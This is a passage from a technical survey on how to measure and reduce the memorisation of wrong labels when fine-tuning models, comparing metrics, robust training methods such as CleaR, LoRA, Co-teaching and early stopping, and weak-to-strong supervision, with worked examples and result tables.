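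Shuffling the labels can't reveal a rule that depends on the input. In the sports team example, shuffling scatters the "location" labels across all organisations, including companies and ministries. The model still predicts "location" only for teams, so agreement falls sharply and the real M looks like memorisation of individual labels. Testing held-out teams would reveal the rule, because the model labels them as locations too. Real errors therefore need the held-out check, and shuffling is enough only when the noise depends only on the class.

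### An information measure with no chance level

Baygorrea and Gomes built the same idea into a single number. Let Y be the clean label, Ỹ the observed label and Ŷ the model's prediction. Their measure, memorisation information, is

I(Ŷ; Ỹ | Y) / H(Ỹ | Y).

The denominator is the uncertainty (entropy) about an example's observed label when its clean label is known. The numerator, the conditional mutual information, is how much of that uncertainty disappears when the model's prediction is also known. The ratio is 0 if the prediction removes none of the uncertainty and 1 if it removes all of it.

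Suppose that 20% of the labels in each of two classes are wrong, and that the model makes no ordinary mistakes but has memorised half of the wrong labels. The uncertainty is 0.500 nats (natural-log units), and the prediction removes 0.186 nats, so memorisation information is 0.186/0.500 = 0.37. For the same model, M is 0.50 and the chance-corrected κ is 0.44. A memorisation information of 0.37 therefore does not mean that the model has memorised 37% of the wrong labels.

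Under class-dependent noise, the measure should be zero on held-out examples. Each observed label is drawn at random based only on the clean label, and the held-out labels had no effect on the trained weights. Among held-out examples with the same clean label, the prediction and the observed label are therefore independent. The training labels did affect the weights, so a positive value on the training set, if larger than chance would produce in a finite sample, shows that the model depends on the particular labels it received.

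In Baygorrea and Gomes's MNIST runs with uniform noise, the measure was between 0.86 and 0.94 on the training set after 200 epochs and between 0.014 and 0.031 on test images with freshly drawn noisy labels. The test values were above zero because of estimation bias, which is larger when there are few examples for each combination of labels. Subtracting the average from shuffled labels brought every test value within 0.0034 of zero. The true test value is zero by construction, so this confirms that the estimate works.

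Memorisation information marks the start of memorisation more consistently than M does. When Baygorrea and Gomes relabelled digits as the next digit up, M reached 10% much earlier at high noise rates than at low ones, but memorisation information took about 11 epochs to reach 0.1 at every rate from 10% to 40%.

Baygorrea and Gomes are cautious about what the measure adds. They proved that accuracy on the observed labels sets a lower limit on it. In the two-class example with 20% noise, a training accuracy of 99% means the measure must be at least 0.89. The measured values were usually within a few hundredths of the limit, so M and clean fit already supplied most of the information. Noise that depends on the input also undermines the measure's interpretation, as it does for the shuffled labels.

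No upper limit of this kind exists. Baygorrea and Gomes proved that with three or more classes, M can be 0 while memorisation information is 1. For the news collection, imagine a model that treats sports articles as follows:

| Observed label of a sports article | Model's prediction |
|---|---|
| Sport (correct) | Sport |
| Business (wrong) | World |
| World (wrong) | Technology |
| Technology (wrong) | Business |

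The model never repeats a wrong label, so M is 0. But the wrong labels have determined every mistake, because anyone who knows that an article is about sport can work out its observed label from the prediction. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a model. A robust method might partly produce this behaviour if it discourages the model from repeating the observed label without leading it to predict the correct one. Reporting R reveals the problem, because R is also 0 here. When M is low and R is high, the problem can affect few examples.

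### Methods that discard or replace labels

A method such as Co-teaching keeps suspect examples out of training. Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 articles have wrong labels, the method rejects 1,800 of them, and the model memorises all 200 that get through. M is then only a little above 10%, because the method filtered out most of the wrong labels before the model could memorise them.

A method that relies only on a loss-based filter to prevent memorisation may be good enough for someone who needs a working classifier, but it may not work as well on other data. The filter works well when wrong labels have clearly larger losses than correct ones. In Zhu's experiments, that was true of uniform noise on AG-News but much less so of the rule-labelled Hausa texts. On data like the Hausa set, far more wrong labels would get through, and nothing else in the method would stop the model from memorising them.

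To separate the effect of the filter from the rest, the experimenter can:

- report M separately for corrupted examples that the filter kept and those it rejected;
- fine-tune a fresh model in the ordinary way on the examples the filter kept, and compare its M with that of the full method;
- count the correctly labelled examples that the filter rejected, and measure the model's accuracy on them.

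The last item guards against a filter that removes wrong labels by removing everything difficult. It also helps to record how many times the model trained on each corrupted example, because the filter's decisions change from epoch to epoch and Co-teaching trains on nearly everything at first. If the model trained on an example only in the first few epochs, a low M could mean that it forgot the label or never learned it. Only a curve that starts early enough can show which happened.

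Liu and colleagues describe relabelling methods that replace the observed label with the model's probabilities for each class, with its single most likely class, or with a mixture of the observed label and the prediction. If the model memorises a wrong replacement, M falls even though the model doesn't give the correct answer. The experimenter should therefore also compute the share of wrong replacement labels that the model predicts. R is again a useful check, since it rises only when the model gives the correct answer.

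### Scoring conditions

The same weights can give different values of M depending on how the model is run during scoring. Dropout can disrupt the fine detail that a memorised label depends on. Data augmentation changes the input, so the model may not reproduce the label it memorised for the original example. If the robust method uses stronger dropout or augmentation than the baseline, and these stay on during scoring, its M will be too low.

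Mixup is an extreme case because it trains on blends of two examples and their labels, so the model never sees an unblended training example. Becker and colleagues scored networks trained this way with an extra pass over the unblended images, without updating the weights. Stronger mixup reduced the memorisation of their arbitrary tags, but much of it remained even at a very high setting.

For methods with a noise transition matrix, M should be computed from the output before the matrix is applied, though this does not always change the result. If 30% of the labels in four classes are wrong and the errors are spread evenly, the matrix turns a probability p into 0.6p + 0.1, which leaves the most likely class unchanged. M is then the same before and after the matrix, although the loss differs.

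The choice of checkpoint can matter more than all of these. In Baygorrea and Gomes's runs, test accuracy peaked before the network had memorised much, so someone who picks the checkpoint with the best clean accuracy will report almost no memorisation for plain cross-entropy. Comparing a robust method at its best checkpoint with a baseline at its last is meaningless, so the same stopping rule has to apply to both.

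A stopping rule that uses only noisy data is more realistic. A classifier with clean accuracy a has an expected accuracy of (1 − η)a + η(1 − a)/(K − 1) on uniformly noisy labels, which rises with a as long as η is below (K − 1)/K. The epoch with the best accuracy on noisy held-out labels should therefore be close to the best epoch on clean ones. Baygorrea and Gomes found that stopping this way, with 1,000 noisy images, lowered test accuracy by 0.3 to 0.4 points at noise rates of 20% to 60% and by 2.0 points at 80%. Training to the last epoch lowered it far more.

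A robust method tested on uniform noise should beat ordinary training with early stopping. Early stopping is less useful for real errors, because a model can score higher on a validation set with the same errors by reproducing them. It also gave almost no benefit on the expert-labelled news sentences.

### Leaving the example out

Even a model that predicts a wrong label, under properly controlled scoring, may not do so because it trained on that example. A direct test is to remove the example and train again. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* turned this test into a definition. For a training algorithm A, a training set S and an example i with input x_i and observed label y_i,

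mem(A, S, i) = Pr[h(x_i) = y_i | h trained on S] − Pr[h(x_i) = y_i | h trained on S without i].

The probabilities are taken over the randomness of training, such as the order of the batches. Suppose 90 of 100 models trained with the football report predict its wrong label, Business, and 5 of 100 trained without it do the same. The score is 0.85, so the models memorised the label. For a sports team labelled as a location, the counts might be 95 with the example and 93 without it. The score is 0.02 because the models learned the error from other teams with the same wrong label.

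The average score over a training set takes little compute to estimate, because it equals the expected gap between accuracy on the training labels and accuracy on new examples with the same kind of noisy labels. In the MNIST runs with 20% noise, the network reached 99.2% accuracy on the observed training labels. Its accuracy was 85.5% on clean test labels, which corresponds to about 68.7% on noisy ones, so the average score was about 0.30. Memorised wrong labels account for about 0.19 of this and memorised correct labels for about 0.11. The network had presumably fitted the noise so closely that it could no longer infer many correct labels from similar images and had to memorise them too.

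Scores for individual examples take much more computation. An estimate with a standard deviation of 0.1 takes about 100 training runs per example, or about five million for a set of 50,000. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* avoids this by training each model on a random 70% of the data. For any example, about 70% of the models trained on it and 30% did not, and the difference between the two groups' rates of predicting its label estimates the score. Every model contributes to the estimate for every example, so 4,000 runs were enough for CIFAR-100 and 2,000 for ImageNet. The scores apply to training on 70% of the data, which may cause somewhat more memorisation than training on the full set because each example has fewer similar ones to support it.

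An experimenter can use the paper's error bound to plan for fewer runs. With subsets of 70%, the standard deviation is at most about 0.03 after 4,000 runs and 0.11 after 400. If fine-tuning a small language model takes 20 minutes, 400 runs take between five and six days on one processor, and the experimenter has to repeat them for each robust method and noise rate. If fine-tuning a model with billions of weights takes three hours, 400 runs take 50 days.

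Methods can be compared without a reliable score for every example, however, because each model trained on a subset gives its own estimate of the average effect. This estimate is M on the corrupted examples the model trained on, minus the share of left-out wrong labels it predicts. A few runs per method may be enough, and the same held-out check distinguishes learned rules from memorised labels. For a fine-tuned model, an example is left out of only the fine-tuning data. If the example and its label were also in the pre-training text, the model may predict the label either way, and the score will be too low.

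Retraining only a network's last layer on random subsets does not measure memorisation properly if the other layers were trained on all the data. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* also describes training one network on all of CIFAR-100, freezing everything except its last layer, and retraining that layer on the random subsets. This was 720 times faster than retraining the whole network, but it found only 38 examples with a score above 0.25, compared with 18,099, because the frozen layers had already learned from the examples left out of each subset. Fine-tuning a model on the whole noisy set and then retraining only its final layer on subsets would have the same problem. Starting again from the original pre-trained weights for each subset avoids it.

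Other methods are designed to avoid retraining altogether. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) uses influence functions, which use the gradient and curvature of the loss at the end of training to estimate the effect of removing an example. In their survey of memorisation and the long tail, Li and colleagues warn that this estimate becomes less accurate in deep networks, where the loss has a complicated shape and its curvature is hard to estimate.

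Becker and colleagues object to defining memorisation by leave-one-out scores. They compared published scores for CIFAR-100 with how easily their add-on could read each image's arbitrary tag, and found almost no correlation (0.08). In their view, a leave-one-out score measures generalisation, because it depends on how well the model can predict an example from the rest of the data. They point out that two near-identical unusual images can both have low scores even if the network has memorised them, because leaving one out still leaves the other in the training data.

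This objection matters for text because data sets often contain reposted or lightly edited passages. If annotators gave both copies of a review the same wrong label, removing one copy would leave the prediction unchanged. The experimenter can avoid this by removing duplicates first or by leaving out all copies together. For wrong labels without copies, the definition fits the question well, because the rest of the data rarely leads a model to predict that particular wrong label.

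Language models show the duplicate effect at a large scale. In *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) used the text itself in place of a label and measured how much more accurately a model predicts a document's tokens if it trained on that document. They trained 400 models, each with about 112 million weights, on random quarters of each of three text collections. A news item in capital letters scored 0.65, while near-identical stock-option reports generated from a template scored about 0.04. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) restates this definition and looks for a measure that needs less computation.

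The hardest documents in these collections also had low leave-one-out scores. Many were badly formatted or in foreign languages, and even the models that had trained on them predicted them poorly. A robust method that slows learning would lower the scores of wrong labels in the same way, so the scores are comparable between methods only when the methods fit the clean data equally well.

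## Experiments that compare robust methods with ordinary fine-tuning

Most published comparisons do not measure memorisation, because they never score the model on its own corrupted training examples. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) acknowledges this limit. It reports fine-tuning a pre-trained encoder for about 160 updates on fewer than 3,000 rows without measuring the fit to the training set, so its results cannot show whether the encoder memorised the corrupted labels. Work on parameter-efficient fine-tuning comes closest to answering whether robust training reduces memorisation of wrong labels.

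### Smaller updates

Kim and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on SST-5 for 20 epochs, using full fine-tuning and four parameter-efficient methods: LoRA, adapters (small extra layers), BitFit (which trains only the constants added inside each layer) and prompt tuning (which adds trainable vectors to the input of each layer). The table gives test accuracy with 60% of the training labels wrong, at the best epoch and averaged over the last few epochs. The uniform errors are random, while the input-dependent ones come from a classifier trained on the original labels. Sentences were switched to the class it rated second most likely, most often when the top two classes were nearly tied.

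| Method | Weights trained | All labels correct | Uniform noise: peak | Uniform noise: last epochs | Input-dependent noise: peak | Input-dependent noise: last epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 100% | 53.4 | 47.9 | 35.5 | 44.8 | 38.9 |
| Adapter | 0.455% | 53.3 | 47.2 | 38.1 | 44.2 | 39.7 |
| LoRA | 0.111% | 53.6 | 48.2 | 46.1 | 44.2 | 39.8 |
| BitFit | 0.078% | 53.0 | 48.1 | 43.5 | 44.8 | 41.6 |
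| Prompt tuning | 0.024% | 52.7 | 47.7 | 45.7 | 42.8 | 38.8 |

Under uniform noise, the methods' peak scores are within one point of each other, so someone who could stop at the best epoch would gain almost nothing from a smaller update. After the peak, full fine-tuning loses 12 points and LoRA loses two. Given the loss curves described earlier, the likely reason is that LoRA memorises fewer wrong labels, though it also fits clean examples somewhat less well.

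Input-dependent errors remove most of the advantage. LoRA's lead over full fine-tuning in the last epochs shrinks from 10.6 points to 0.9, and prompt tuning finishes level with full fine-tuning. These errors follow the boundary between similar classes, a pattern that a few trainable weights may be enough to learn. At a noise rate of 40%, LoRA's lead shrinks less, from 4.6 points under uniform noise to 3.0 under input-dependent noise.

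On BANKING77, which sorts bank customers' questions into 77 intents, the gap under 60% uniform noise was wider, with LoRA finishing at 77.5% and full fine-tuning at 58.5%. When 40% of the labels were moved to one particular wrong class, full fine-tuning peaked higher than LoRA (66.9% against 64.5%) but finished lower (54.6% against 61.8%). Kim and colleagues searched five learning rates for each method, and the rates for the parameter-efficient methods were ten times higher. They do not say whether they used clean or noisy data to choose among them.

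### Routing suspect examples around the trainable weights

CleaR, the method that Kim and colleagues built on these findings, is meant to train the small number of trainable weights mostly on correct labels. It first trains normally for three to ten epochs. It then fits two bell curves to the training losses, as DivideMix does, and uses the probability p that an example belongs to the low-loss curve as the estimated probability that its label is correct. In each layer, the example passes through the trainable module with probability γp, where γ is a cap between 0.5 and 1. Otherwise it passes through the pre-trained layer alone, so its label cannot change that layer's trainable module.

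If the football report labelled Business has p = 0.1 and γ is 0.8, it goes through an average of about one trainable module per pass in BERT, which has 12 layers. An article with p = 0.95 goes through about nine. In 37% of passes the football report skips every module, and its wrong label trains only the classification layer on top. CleaR also adds a loss term that keeps each prediction close to the average of several earlier ones, because random routing would otherwise make training unstable.

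Kim and colleagues removed or replaced each part in turn, using adapters on SST-5 with 60% uniform noise.

| Training | Peak accuracy | Last epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Routing and consistency term (CleaR) | 50.4 | 49.7 |
| Routing only | 49.9 | 48.6 |
| Consistency term only | 48.4 | 41.1 |
| Neither | 47.2 | 40.0 |
| Fixed filter: suspect examples skip every module | 48.1 | 44.2 |
| Random routing | 47.5 | 40.5 |
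| Reversed routing, favouring suspect examples | 46.9 | 34.3 |

Random routing is a useful control because it also leaves modules out and so slows learning in a similar way. It did hardly better than no routing, so the benefit comes from the estimated probabilities. The fixed filter, which used the same estimates, did worse than random draws weighted by them, perhaps because a hard cut-off turns every misjudged example into a complete error.

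This study also measured the shares of correct and wrong labels that each model reproduced after fine-tuning. With CleaR, the share of correct labels rose considerably for the parameter-efficient methods, while the share of wrong labels stayed the same or fell. Slow learning would have lowered both shares, so these results rule it out as the explanation, which a flat memorisation curve alone could not do. Models trained with the fixed filter memorised more wrong labels than those trained with weighted routing.

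Kim and colleagues plot these shares without correcting for chance matches, which are not negligible on SST-5. A model that fits the clean examples better makes fewer ordinary errors, so it matches fewer wrong labels by accident. An unchanged share could therefore hide a small rise in memorisation. The paper also compares the models only at the end of training, and does not compare CleaR with the earlier epoch at which ordinary training reached the same clean fit.

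Peak accuracy partly fills that gap, because picking the best test epoch amounts to ideal early stopping. CleaR with adapters peaked at 50.4%, against 47.9% for full fine-tuning. But full fine-tuning with Co-teaching, which was given the true noise rate, peaked at 50.1%. Most of CleaR's advantage over Co-teaching comes after the peak. Over the last epochs, CleaR averaged 49.7% and Co-teaching averaged 46.1%. Two other robust methods helped much less. Label correction with averaged predictions (SELC) finished at 39.7%, and random disturbance of the gradient (STGN) finished at 38.6%.

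On 20 Newsgroups with 60% noise, CleaR lowered BitFit's final accuracy from 61.2% to 58.2%. With input-dependent noise, it raised LoRA's final accuracy from 39.8% to 44.8%, but the paper gives no separate counts of memorised labels for that case. CleaR's results are averages over ten random seeds, and the paper doesn't give the number of seeds for the baselines. CleaR also had two extra settings to tune, the length of the warm-up and γ.

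### How much low rank explains

Steele's theory of why LoRA resists wrong labels comes from a preprint that should be read with caution. It is based on the r(d + k − r) degrees of freedom introduced earlier. If there are more training examples than degrees of freedom, there must be some labellings that LoRA cannot fit.

A straight line, which has two adjustable numbers, cannot pass through every possible set of three points, but it can pass through any three that lie in a row. The labels in a given training set may be just as easy to fit, which is why Steele calls the bound existential. The bound also concerns exact outputs, whereas a classifier only has to score the observed label highest.

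Steele's method for detecting wrong labels, which compares a rank-4 low-rank adapter with a rank-16 one, depends more directly on the number of degrees of freedom. The supporting argument assumes that the wrong labels far outnumber the small adapter's degrees of freedom and fall far short of the large one's. Steele used DistilBERT, whose matrices are 768 × 768, so a single matrix gives 6,128 degrees of freedom at rank 4 and 24,320 at rank 16. If Steele used all 120,000 training texts of AG News, a noise rate of 30% means 36,000 wrong labels, and the assumption fails because this is more than either adapter's count. It also fails if we count all 12 matrices that the adapters change, because the totals of 73,536 and 291,840 are both above 36,000.

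The detector nevertheless worked on AG News, where its F1 score for finding wrong labels was 91.1%. A more likely reason is that small adapters learn exceptions more slowly. Steele has a theorem about speed too, which puts the start of memorisation at a time proportional to

(1/σ_r) × log(1/η),

where η is the noise rate and σ_r is the r-th largest singular value of the gradients on clean data, a measure of how strongly the weakest shared pattern drives learning. Raising the rank adds a smaller singular value to the list, so for a fixed list the formula predicts later memorisation at higher rank. Steele's experiment found earlier memorisation at higher rank, which fits intuition but not the formula, although the paper presents it as agreement.

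A third theorem describes how the best rank depends on label noise. It splits the expected error into a part that falls with rank, because a larger update can represent more, and parts that grow with rank and with noise. The best rank is then proportional to (1 + η)^(−1/(2α+1)), where α describes how quickly the task's signal concentrates in a few directions. For the values of α that Steele considers typical, between 1 and 2, going from no noise to 40% noise lowers the best rank by only 6 to 11%, for example from 8 to about 7.

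The rank experiment is the most direct evidence, and it supports a limit on fitting. However, Steele plots the results without giving the figures, so it is unclear how far below 100% training accuracy the smallest adapters stayed. This matters because, at 40% noise, even a model with 99% training accuracy would have memorised at least 97.5% of the wrong labels.

The comparison of test accuracy is even weaker. With 30% uniform noise on AG News, ordinary cross-entropy scored 91.53%, label smoothing (which trains on slightly softened labels) 91.66%, Co-teaching 91.51% and Steele's method 91.46%. The first three scores come from a single seed. On IMDB, cross-entropy scored 88.01% and Steele's method 86.47%. The paper contains no full fine-tuning run, so it doesn't test whether LoRA resists noise better than full fine-tuning. Its bibliography also gives the wrong title and authors for CleaR, which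 is a reason to check its other references.

LoRA did not outperform full fine-tuning in one direct test. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* trained GPT-2 on Yelp reviews with 40% of the labels flipped, and test accuracy was 75.51% with full fine-tuning and 73.92% with LoRA. The test set had 1,000 reviews, so the 1.6-point gap is within sampling error. Training lasted three epochs, compared with 20 in Kim and colleagues' experiment, so it may have been too short for a difference to appear.

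### Flipped labels in larger models

The same study, from April 2026, fine-tuned Qwen2 and Llama-2 with QLoRA, which trains LoRA adapters on a model whose own weights are compressed to 4 bits. It tested the models only on clean data, so it does not measure memorisation, but it is useful here for what it shows about chance variation.

Llama-2's one-point gain on Yelp reviews with 30% of the labels flipped, mentioned earlier, may be just sampling error. One point is ten of the 1,000 test reviews, and each score has a standard error of about 0.7 points.

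Random seeds matter far more. The paper repeated the 40% condition with three further seeds, keeping everything else the same.

| Seed | Accuracy, correct labels | Accuracy, 40% of labels flipped |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.5% | 95.7% |
| 22 | 94.5% | 83.5% |
| 7 | 94.0% | 27.2% |

The default seed had given 85.13% accuracy. With seed 1, the noisy model again beat the clean one, but with seed 7 its accuracy fell far below the 50% expected from guessing. The models had to write out the label as text, and Llama-2 scored 1.13% before fine-tuning, presumably because it seldom wrote a valid label. With seed 7, the noisy model may also have stopped writing valid labels, or it may have mostly written the opposite label, and these cannot be distinguished from accuracy alone.

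Results on question answering were also unstable. On SQuAD, where the model finds the answer to a question in a passage, Llama-2's F1 score was 85.72 with correct answers, 79.00 with 20% of the answers swapped for random ones, 52.2 with 30% and 73.93 with 40%. Memorisation does not explain why the score was lower at 30% than at 40%. Researchers who compare robust methods using one seed per method could easily mistake variation of this size for an effect.

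The appendix shows that GPT-2's accuracy of 75.51% came from label flips chosen for their estimated influence on the model. Random flips at the same rate left accuracy at 82.3%, so the difficulty of a test depends on which labels are flipped as well as on the noise rate.

Image experiments have controlled for these problems more thoroughly. In *Benchmarking Geospatial Foundation Models under Calibrated Label Errors*, Saif, Rahman and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned image encoders to label satellite and aerial photographs pixel by pixel. For each random seed, they trained every model on the same corrupted labels. They counted two models as equally robust only if a statistical test showed that the difference was within three points. Otherwise, they reported the smallest difference the experiment could have detected.

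In a comparison by Saif and colleagues, encoders pre-trained on satellite pictures and on web pictures seemed to differ in robustness when each used the learning rate selected for it. At a shared rate, the two were equivalent on eight of nine data sets. The researchers added this second analysis after the first result and label it exploratory. On four of five data sets with real faulty labels, those labels reduced accuracy more than simulated errors of similar severity did.

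### Early stopping as the baseline

Robust methods often look good against a model trained until it has memorised everything. *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?* (Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues, 2022) used a fairer baseline, ordinary fine-tuning stopped at the best epoch on a validation set with the same kind of errors. It applied the same stopping rule to the four robust methods. It also gave Co-teaching the true noise rate and one version of loss correction the true transition matrix, neither of which is available in practice.

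The table gives test accuracy, averaged over five runs for AG-News and ten for the other two data sets. Under single-flip noise, all the mislabelled examples of a class get the same wrong label. The news headlines in the Yorùbá and Hausa sets were labelled with keyword rules, and 33% of the Yorùbá labels and 50% of the Hausa labels are wrong.

| Training | AG-News, 70% uniform | AG-News, 45% single-flip | Yorùbá, rules | Hausa, rules |
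|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, correct labels | 94.4 | 94.4 | 74.5 | 83.6 |
| Ordinary, until the loss converges | 43.8 | 64.7 | 63.9 | 47.0 |
| Ordinary, early stopping | 85.5 | 88.9 | 64.7 | 47.0 |
| Co-teaching | 84.7 | 88.0 | 61.4 | 31.7 |
| Loss correction, true matrix | 83.9 | 92.9 | 66.0 | 46.6 |
| Loss correction, learned matrix | 84.8 | 88.9 | 61.3 | 35.4 |
| Label smoothing | 86.6 | 90.9 | 65.4 | 46.4 |

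With 70% uniform noise, early stopping recovered almost 42 points, and the best robust method added about one more. On AG-News, the largest gain over early stopping was four points, from using the true noise matrix under single-flip noise. On IMDB with 40% of the labels flipped, Co-teaching scored 89.4% and early stopping 85.9%, but early stopping's scores had a standard deviation of 2.8 points.

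Zhu and colleagues also plotted test accuracy over training with 40% uniform label noise. Most of the robust methods kept BERT from fitting the noise in the long run, but their peak accuracy was not significantly higher than that of BERT trained without them. The methods therefore mainly reduced memorisation late in training, rather than improving on an ordinary model stopped at the right time. Because the plot shows test accuracy, it gives only indirect evidence of how much the models memorised.

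The experiments include one measurement on the training set, the test described earlier of how well an example's loss at the stopping point reveals a wrong label. On this test, none of the four methods made wrong labels easier to distinguish from correct ones than ordinary training did.

Under simulated noise, early stopping with a noisy validation set worked almost as well as with a clean one. The difference on AG-News was below 0.6 points up to 60% uniform or 40% single-flip noise, and about two points at the highest noise rates. With the rule-made labels, the difference was one to two points.

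Early stopping did not improve results on the Hausa headlines. For the class "nigeria", the wrong labels outnumbered the correct ones, so a model that fits the majority of those labels has already learned the mistake. Co-teaching scored 15 points lower than ordinary fine-tuning. It keeps the examples with the smallest losses, and these are often mislabelled when a keyword rule is easier to learn than the real topic.

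### Real annotation errors

Merdjanovska and colleagues ran a similar test on named entity recognition, using their six sets of real errors and one set of corrected labels. They compared six methods with ordinary fine-tuning of XLM-RoBERTa over three runs, tuning on noisy validation data and measuring F1 on clean test sentences. Their memorisation curves cover only ordinary fine-tuning, so their comparison of methods is limited to test performance.

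Confident learning removes annotations that it classifies as wrong. CrossWeigh and L2R (learning to reweight) reduce the weight of doubtful annotations. Co-regularisation trains several models together and uses their agreement to delay memorisation. BOND and MSR (meta self-refinement) train a student model on a teacher's confident predictions.

Three oracles set upper limits. The first picks the epoch that scores best on the clean test set, the second trains only on sentences without label errors, and the third continues training on a small amount of additional clean data. The published averages include the corrected training set, which has no wrong labels to memorise, so the table also gives the average over the six noisy sets.

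| Training | Corrected labels | Average, six noisy sets | Average, all seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 94.0 | 74.4 | 77.2 |
| Confident learning | 93.7 | 74.3 | 77.0 |
| CrossWeigh | 93.5 | 72.9 | 75.8 |
| L2R | 90.3 | 70.6 | 73.4 |
| Co-regularisation | 93.7 | 74.5 | 77.2 |
| BOND | 89.9 | 74.7 | 76.9 |
| MSR | 92.8 | 76.0 | 78.4 |
| Oracle stopping | 94.1 | 75.1 | 77.8 |
| Additional clean data | 94.1 | 80.8 | 82.7 |
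| Oracle subset | 94.0 | 84.7 | 86.0 |

Only MSR clearly beat ordinary fine-tuning on average, by 1.7 points on the noisy sets. Its advantage depended on the source of the errors. It gained five points on the labels from knowledge bases but lost two on the crowd workers' majority vote, where its three runs varied widely. BOND was best on the majority vote, and L2R on the GPT-3.5 labels. When the labels were correct, L2R and BOND scored about four points lower than ordinary fine-tuning.

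Oracle stopping gained less than a point, which fits the finding that XLM-RoBERTa learns real errors from the first epoch. Methods that delay memorisation, such as co-regularisation, therefore have no clean early phase to prolong, and co-regularisation matched the baseline.

The results on the expert labels show that test scores are a poor measure of memorisation. A model trained on the oracle subset never saw a wrong label, so it cannot have memorised one. It scored 90.3, compared with 89.8 for ordinary training on all the expert labels and 94.0 for training on corrected labels. Removing every error raised the score by only half a point because the filter also removed sentences that the model needed. On the GPT-3.5 labels, the same perfect filter raised the score by 13 points. A robust method could therefore eliminate memorisation but barely improve the test score on one set while greatly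 improving it on another.

The robust methods did no better on German news articles. Only confident learning matched ordinary fine-tuning on average. MSR gained six points on GPT-3.5 labels but lost nearly three on expert labels. Models trained on the oracle subsets of these two label sets scored 82.7 and 83.1, compared with 90.2 for fully corrected labels. Merdjanovska and colleagues suspect that the sentences missing from the subsets were the difficult ones.

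### Labels from a weaker model

When a small model labels data for a larger one, its mistakes are systematic, and the larger model may learn to reproduce them. Burns and colleagues' *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) studied this with models from the GPT-4 family. They fine-tuned a small model on correct labels, used its predictions to train a large student, and trained another copy of the large model on correct labels as a ceiling. As *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) sets out, the usual score is the performance gap recovered:

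PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor).

A PGR of 0 means the student does no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means it does as well as it would if trained on correct labels. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often had a PGR above 0.5. In predicting which chatbot answer people prefer, their PGR was usually about 0.1.

PGR depends only on test accuracy, so it does not measure how many of the supervisor's errors the student copied. Suppose that on a two-class task the supervisor is right 70% of the time and the ceiling accuracy is 90%. One student agrees with every correct label and copies two-thirds of the errors. Another agrees with 90% of the correct labels and copies 43% of the errors. Both are 80% accurate and have a PGR of 0.5.

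Burns and colleagues therefore also measured agreement, the share of test inputs on which student and supervisor give the same answer, separately for inputs the supervisor got right and inputs it got wrong. After ordinary fine-tuning, overall agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, so the student must have copied some of the supervisor's errors. For example, if the supervisor is 70% accurate and agreement is 80%, the student shares at least a third of the supervisor's errors.

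Because these are test inputs, the student is copying a pattern there rather than individual labels. Detecting memorised labels would also require measuring how closely the student fits the supervisor's errors on the training inputs. Overfitting often began before the end of the first epoch, when the student had seen each example at most once. On the language tasks, stopping at the epoch that scored best against the true labels gave a PGR 15 percentage points higher than training to the end.

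To reduce copying, Burns and colleagues added a confidence loss. *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (2024) gives it as

L = (1 − γ) × CE(f(x), y_w) + γ × CE(f(x), f̂(x)),

where CE is cross-entropy, y_w is the weak label, f(x) is the student's output and f̂(x) is the class the student currently favours. The weight γ starts at zero and grows during training. For the football report with γ = 0.5, Business gains 0.93 on Sport in one step instead of 1.93. Once γ exceeds one half, the student's own choice has the larger share of the target, so a student that firmly disagrees with the label can go on disagreeing. If it has already adopted the supervisor's error, the same term entrenches it.

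With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median performance gap recovered (PGR) on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. The confidence loss did slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning when the student was small. It also reduced the student's agreement with the supervisor, much more on inputs where the supervisor was wrong than where it was right. This difference is better evidence than a test score that the loss reduced memorisation of wrong labels.

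In a two-class task, a model that mislabels an input its supervisor also mislabelled must give the same wrong label, whether it copied the error or made its own. The inputs that a small supervisor gets wrong are probably harder, so a large model would get some of them wrong even after training on correct labels. Burns and colleagues plot results for both the confidence loss and ordinary fine-tuning. For both methods, the baseline for agreement with the supervisor's errors would be the error rate on the same inputs of the ceiling model, which is the large model trained on correct labels.

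Larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to fit them. Burns and colleagues suggest that pre-trained models have difficulty fitting other models' errors when fine-tuning data are limited. Their first experiments with different error types indicated that harder-to-imitate errors do less harm.

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, show that a student that learns linearly from fixed features inherits the part of its supervisor's error that those features can represent and filters out the rest. In their example, two pairs of supervisors have the same average squared error of 5, but the student's error is 3 with one pair and 6 with the other. The theorem does not directly apply to fine-tuning all the weights, which is not linear in the labels. It still explains why a noise rate or a supervisor's accuracy poorly predicts how many errors a student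 will reproduce.

Theoretical work also finds that training time matters. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analyses a small convolutional network trained on labels from a weaker one. With plenty of data, the student corrected errors in those labels early in training, but longer training could then make the student worse.

Follow-up experiments mostly go back to reporting test scores. *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) found that the confidence loss helped GPT-2 students only slightly on a data set about harmless answers, and that reversing the direction of the cross-entropy helped more consistently. This roughly agrees with the original result, where large gains came only when the gap between supervisor and student was large.

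In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) studied mathematics problems and warned that discarding wrongly labelled questions also lowers the quality of the questions that remain. Their two-stage method improves both labels and questions, and reached a PGR of 100% for some models. A student can recover the whole gap this way because it trains on better labels, even if it is just as likely as before to learn any wrong label it sees. *Trust Functions* (2026) likewise treats the task as choosing which weak labels to believe.

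### Flipped preferences

Preference tuning uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked as better. A wrong label marks the worse answer instead. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model to make the marked answer more likely relative to the other. Robust versions weaken the training signal from pairs that look mislabelled, and researchers usually judge the resulting model by how often its answers win against those of a model trained normally.

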